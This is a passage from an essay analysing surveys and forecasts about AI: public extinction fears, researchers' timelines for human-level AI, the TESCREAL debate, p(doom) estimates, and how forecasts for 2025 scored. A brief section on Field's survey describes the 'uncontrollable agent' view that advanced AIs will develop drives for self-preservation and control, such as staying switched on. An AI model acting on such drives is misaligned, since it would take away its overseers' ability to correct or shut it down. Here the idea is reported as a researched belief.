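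The samples and dates differ, but the main pattern is consistent with most people seeing extinction as possible and a minority seeing it as probable. Only the last two rows are forecasts. The 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat concerned", an answer that even someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand might choose.

It is doubtful that the 27% and the 17% hold those forecasts as firmly as the words suggest. People who really believed AI would kill everyone might be expected to list it among their top concerns. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not list AI, so only about 2% did both.

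People may also leave a danger off a list of political issues because they see no way to vote against it, or because prices and rents are more pressing. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that he worried about losing his job to driverless lorries and brought up the film *Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control AI. The low ranking is good evidence that the fear doesn't yet guide many votes, but weaker evidence that it is insincere.

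Bogus respondents, a known problem in opt-in web samples, may also inflate the 17% by several points, though an error that size would hardly matter for the 73%.

### When researchers expected HLMI

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It analysed 1,580 responses, from about 10% of the people it had contacted.

| Combined forecast | October 2023 | December 2024 |
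|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2116 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier in 14 months, after moving 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labour moved 18 years earlier. The two dates are still 56 years apart, so the puzzle in the earlier surveys remains. The same survey can still be used to support the view that researchers expect machines to replace workers in this generation, or the view that they expect it later.

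Fewer people replied than in 2023, when the response rate was 15%. If researchers who expected HLMI soon were more likely to reply than before, that could explain part of the five-year shift. The shift is also much smaller than the 17-year difference that question format made in 2023. But it continues the direction of the previous survey, which makes it easier to believe.

The forecasts were nearly two years old when they were published, and the respondents had seen none of the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026 when they answered. It would be a mistake to compare the forecasts with the autumn 2026 polls as if researchers and the public had been reacting to the same events.

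None of the 2026 public polls above asked for a year. The median answer in the Sentience Institute's mid-2023 survey implied human-level AI by about 2028. That is 14 years before the researchers' date for HLMI, though respondents may have had a lower standard in mind. The gap between GovAI's 2018 public poll and the researchers' 2016 forecast was 35 years. Almost all of the narrowing came from the researchers, who moved closer to a date the public had given, perhaps without much thought, before ChatGPT existed.

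### Where experts and the public disagreed

Experts and the public disagree most clearly about whether AI will do good. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts working in the United States, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. It asked the public many of the same questions in August 2024 and published the comparison in 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. And 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

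The public and the experts also disagreed about jobs. While 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, only 39% of the experts did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people who build or study AI foresaw an upheaval and outsiders didn't. The experts' answers could still be consistent with AI Impacts' date of 2042 for HLMI, because employers may take years to adopt such machines and new kinds of work could replace the old. Pew's experts, who all worked in the United States, were also a different group from AI Impacts' respondents.

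Polls give little support to the idea that the public would feel better about AI if it knew more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, tested how much American adults knew about what current AI can do, and found that those who knew more were more likely to see risks in advanced AI and to want stronger regulation. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 44% of the first group were excited about AI, compared with 12% of the second. People who follow AI closely seem to expect both more harm and more benefit from it.

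Members of the public who know a lot about AI therefore don't simply come to share the experts' hopes. Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better, because people who think well of AI choose to work on it, or because they expect to gain from it personally. In February 2026, 23% of Americans told Pew that AI's effect on them personally over the next 20 years would be positive, while 31% said it would be negative. They were gloomier still about society as a whole, with 16% expecting a positive effect and 40% a negative one. Another 19% weren't sure about the effect on themselves and 13% weren't sure about society. Pew offered no answer option for people who expected AI to have little effect.

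## Whether the predictors agree with one another, and how they have scored

American AI experts were more hopeful than the public in Pew's 2024 surveys, but the experts disagreed a lot among themselves. The people who expected an AI revolution from 2020 on included company founders, investors, academics and campaigners against AI, though some critics think most of the prominent ones belong to a single movement.

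### The case for a shared ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known version of this argument. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven sets of ideas:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.
- **Extropianism:** the first organised transhumanist movement, from around 1990.
- **Singularitarianism:** a version of transhumanism centred on the Singularity.
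- **Cosmism:** people will merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism:** a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism:** the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

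In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres, a former longtermist, argues that each set of ideas grew out of earlier ones and that the same people often shaped several of them. In Torres's account, the common vision is a future of abundance and immortality among the stars, and AGI is the most direct way to get there. Torres argues that this vision is a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI, and that the profit motive matters too, but no more than the ideology.

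Nick Bostrom is a common example. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres describes him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. Bostrom's institute also shared offices with effective altruists for years.

On this account, even bitter opponents belong in the same group. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks developing AI is a moral duty. Torres says the "doomers" and "accelerationists" imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

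Gebru and Torres also connect the movement to eugenics. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarises their 2024 paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The page traces the drive for AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argues that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people building it. One link is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the argument to claim that the humanity the people building AGI hope to save leaves out Black and marginalised people, and that fear of an apocalypse drives them to build AGI first instead of stopping.

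According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some critics think these origins undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on keeping advanced AI under control. The history of an idea can show why people adopted it and whose interests they overlooked, but we can't use it to determine whether machines will be able to do most jobs by 2040.

### Shared premises and separate beliefs

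In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual premises. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as that citizens should elect their leaders, and they still disagree about most of politics. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs held all the others. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

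Torres's definitions make the dispute harder to settle. In the first Truthdig article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" first as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one. Under the looser definition, someone who is a transhumanist and cosmist and someone who is an effective altruist and longtermist could both qualify without sharing any of the ideologies.

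Asking a broad sample of AI developers about each belief would show whether the beliefs go together, but AI Impacts and GovAI have published no such results from their surveys of researchers. Gebru and Torres rely on the writings and connections of prominent people. This is good evidence that a network exists, but it can't show how typical people like Bostrom are, because they became examples by having so many connections. Nearly three-quarters of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought an AI revolution plausible this century, and it is hard to believe that most of them were transhumanists or longtermists.

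Other critics object to the political picture. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, guests on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms. But their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* argues that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym hides.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists". In their account, transformationalists openly disagree about when and how AGI will arrive and whether it will be good or bad, but they share a view of history in which technology follows long-run patterns and keeps advancing in one direction. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay supplied three mechanisms that later writers reused: technological progress accelerates, intelligent machines design better ones, and competitors race to be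 first.

Fisher and Severini also find that transformationalists differ in how certain they are. "Strong" transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil think the transformation is inevitable, while "weak" ones such as Bostrom think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. All this comes from reading well-known authors, so less prominent believers may think differently. Still, it suggests that predictors agree more in their reasoning than in their dates or hopes.

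### The cryptocurrency charge

People on social media often say that those now promoting AI are the same people who promoted cryptocurrency a few years earlier, and that they deserve no more trust this time. This accusation combines two claims, that the two groups largely overlap and that the overlap discredits the forecasts about AI.

Some people belong to both worlds. Torres counts Sam Bankman-Fried as a TESCREAList. He was an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency company FTX and, in Brennan's words, "went on to commit an enormous fraud". Torres also names Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency millionaire who supplied much of the funding for the Future of Life Institute. But Buterin's money supported an attempt to slow AI down, since the institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

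Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud and that every large movement includes some people who do evil. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the movement for his crimes, but it doesn't show how many people were enthusiastic about both technologies.

Measuring the overlap would take a survey of people who expected an AI revolution and of similar people who didn't. If 30% of the first group had once promoted cryptocurrency, but so had 30% of other technology investors of the same age, the overlap would have nothing to do with AI. The surveys of researchers by AI Impacts and GovAI don't measure this overlap. Social media posts are a poor substitute for a survey, since different people may have been posting during the cryptocurrency and AI booms.

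Even a large overlap would be weak evidence about AI itself. If somebody praises whatever they have invested in, it makes sense to ignore their praise, but their bias doesn't show that the opposite is true or that forecasters with nothing to sell are wrong.

### Hope and fear in the same people

AI researchers disagree about whether to welcome the revolution, and many are both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% were optimistic on balance about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) therefore held both views.

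Across the whole survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and more than half of those respondents were optimists on balance. Many pessimists also saw a chance of the opposite result, with 59% giving extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Researchers were divided over how fast AI should advance. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose something faster. More than half (55%) thought that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But when shown a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted, 54% called this a very important problem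 or one of the most important in the field.

Most of these researchers had not predicted an imminent revolution. Respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, came much closer to doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part around the start of 2025. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, whereas only 38% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

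The AI Digest's respondents agreed about both the date and the danger, but the website had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. People who follow the same few writers on AI are likely to think alike, and Epoch AI describes the respondents' combination of views as fairly common within the AI safety community. Andreessen and his admirers, who also expect great things of AI, would probably have answered the question about danger very differently.

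Prominent people disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figures come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The people on it may have had different catastrophes or time spans in mind, but such differences could not plausibly explain a gap this wide.

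### Two clusters of belief

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Most of the AI safety researchers among them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

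Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

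*The Economics of p(doom)* overstates Field's results by describing them as two polarised camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The method also groups statements, not people. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to different clusters.

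A person can reasonably agree with both. An engineer may think newspapers exaggerate the danger of a bridge collapsing and still want colleagues to check the bolts.

Field suggests that ignorance explains some of the lack of concern, because the least worried respondents knew least about ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals will pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field reports in his abstract that 21% of respondents had heard of it. In his detailed results, however, the categories "never heard of it" and "heard of it" together account for 63%, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little, so the two results can't both be right. In any case, people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so concern may lead to knowledge instead.

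Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, the statement that bears most directly on whether a revolution is imminent. Safety researchers were more inclined to agree, averaging 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, about ten people at most, so their average could easily be unrepresentative.

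For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to that automation, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects.

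The interviewees disagreed, however, about how soon this would happen and what governments should do. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Almost all of them favoured rules that would make AI companies more transparent, but they were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response if an AI system crossed them.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and others through acquaintances, so the 20 out of 25 can't represent AI researchers generally. The interviews are more useful as evidence about people who already took the idea seriously. Even these people agreed much more on how AI would develop than on a forecast or a policy.

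### Kurzweil, Hinton and others over time

Ray Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029, as he did long before ChatGPT.

Kurzweil's theory helps explain why. According to Fisher and Severini, he sees progress as a series of S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, but another takes over and the overall trend continues. Someone who believes this has little reason to change a predicted date when one approach to AI stalls or another succeeds. Kurzweil's consistency is therefore weak evidence that he followed events closely, though if human-level AI does arrive around 2029, he will have predicted the date decades ahead.

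Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make the AI boom of the 2010s possible, told interviewers in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. By his own account, then, he was not an early predictor of a near-term revolution. In May 2023 he left Google over his fears about AI and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. He has also said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in temperament than in technical judgement, and has put his own concern down to being "mildly depressed".

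Yudkowsky has long expected AI to transform the world but has reversed his view of whether that would be good. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres dates the change to the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky began to think that a singularity might destroy humanity instead of leading to paradise. He now campaigns for an indefinite halt to AI research, enforced if necessary by military strikes. A test of whether he "predicted an AI revolution" would miss this reversal, because he has expected one throughout.

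Other predictors revised their dates gradually. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. By 2022, before ChatGPT came out, her own median was 2040. Grace and colleagues list Holden Karnofsky's 2021 median as 2060, which is compatible with his 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

Karnofsky's date matches the one AI researchers gave in 2022 for HLMI, though the milestones differ. He evidently took AI much more seriously than other people did without expecting it much sooner. He thought that even a modest chance within 20 years justified spending money and effort on it. Before ChatGPT, Kurzweil, Cotra and Karnofsky all expected an enormous change, but their dates spanned 31 years. Three people are too few to show how widely predictors' dates varied overall, but their forecasts do show that people could expect a revolution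 without expecting it soon.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 brought together specialists in AI or other dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Grace and colleagues report the answers to one of its questions, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

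| Group | Median probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but it is much less certain because fewer AI experts took part. The tournament had 88 superforecasters and a combined total of 59 AI, nuclear and biological experts.

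Superforecasters have the better general record, but it comes from questions that resolved within a few years. No one has a record on forecasts that run to the end of a century. The specialists know more about the subject, but people who already thought extinction likely may have been more inclined to specialise in it.

Waiting until 2100 won't help much in deciding whose forecast of extinction from AI was right, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if it happens, and their scores will barely differ if it doesn't. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009, both of which are excellent.

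### Forecasts for 2025

Shorter-term forecasts can be scored, including those in the AI Digest survey, whose 421 respondents predicted how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2025. About half of the survey covered benchmarks, and the rest covered risks, revenue and public opinion. The table shows the main results from Epoch AI. Figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results some respondents may not have seen.

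| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
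| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-Bench Verified and too low for Cybench. Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it wrote its analysis when the recorded result was 66.3%. That result has since been corrected to 72.6%, which makes the median forecast nearly 13 points too low.

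These forecasts were still much better than a prediction of no change, which would have missed every benchmark by a wide margin unless it included o3's score on SWE-Bench Verified. But without forecasts from people who doubted that AI would advance quickly, nobody can say whether those who expected it to did better.

Respondents did worse on the risks. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the result gives no sign of special insight.

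Most of the error came from the question about weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, despite the latter's good record on other subjects, drastically underestimated this kind of help.

The largest miss was on revenue, which reached almost twice the median forecast. This was partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion.

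### Short and long timelines

Epoch AI also compared the survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "later" group also expected it very soon by most people's standards. A cut-off at 2030 would put even Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, on the side of long timelines, because his median date for AGI was about 2031. The comparison therefore doesn't show that believers and sceptics are equally good forecasters.

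Individual results are suggestive at most. Cotra came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record elsewhere, came 14th. Cotra had worked on AI forecasts for at least five years, so her result fits the idea that some early believers understood the subject unusually well. But luck must account for a large part of the ranking, because only ten of the survey's 11 questions could be scored, and a generally fast or slow year for AI would have affected most of the benchmarks together.

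### Why benchmark scores don't settle the argument about society

A forecast can help decide between two theories only if they predict different things. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to become extremely capable. Suppose each had given AI an 80% chance of passing some test, while a sceptic had given it 20%. Under Bayes' rule, an event multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If AI passes, the odds favouring Yudkowsky over the sceptic quadruple (80/20). The odds between Yudkowsky and Andreessen don't change (80/80), although Yudkowsky expects extinction and Andreessen expects prosperity.

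Benchmarks are also tidier than most work. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven self-contained problems, each with a clear score that the AI can use to track its progress. Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, with less immediate feedback. An AI could match human experts on the test and still be unable to run a laboratory. Employers would still have to buy the AI, trust it and reorganise work around it before most people noticed much difference in their lives.

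Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how well they think benchmark scores indicate progress towards HLMI. If both correctly forecast the same score for next year, the result will not help settle their disagreement.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. Revenue in 2025 counts against the second half of that claim, because it far exceeded what even the AI Digest's enthusiastic respondents had predicted. But revenue measures what customers are willing to pay rather than what they gain, so a company that finds little use for its thousands of subscriptions adds as much as one that transforms its business with them.

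The same respondents, who underestimated how fast the industry would grow, overestimated how much the public would care. They expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those who gave much higher forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to lead more people to name the issue. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters do worse on social effects partly because good data to extrapolate from is scarcer, and recommends collecting more.
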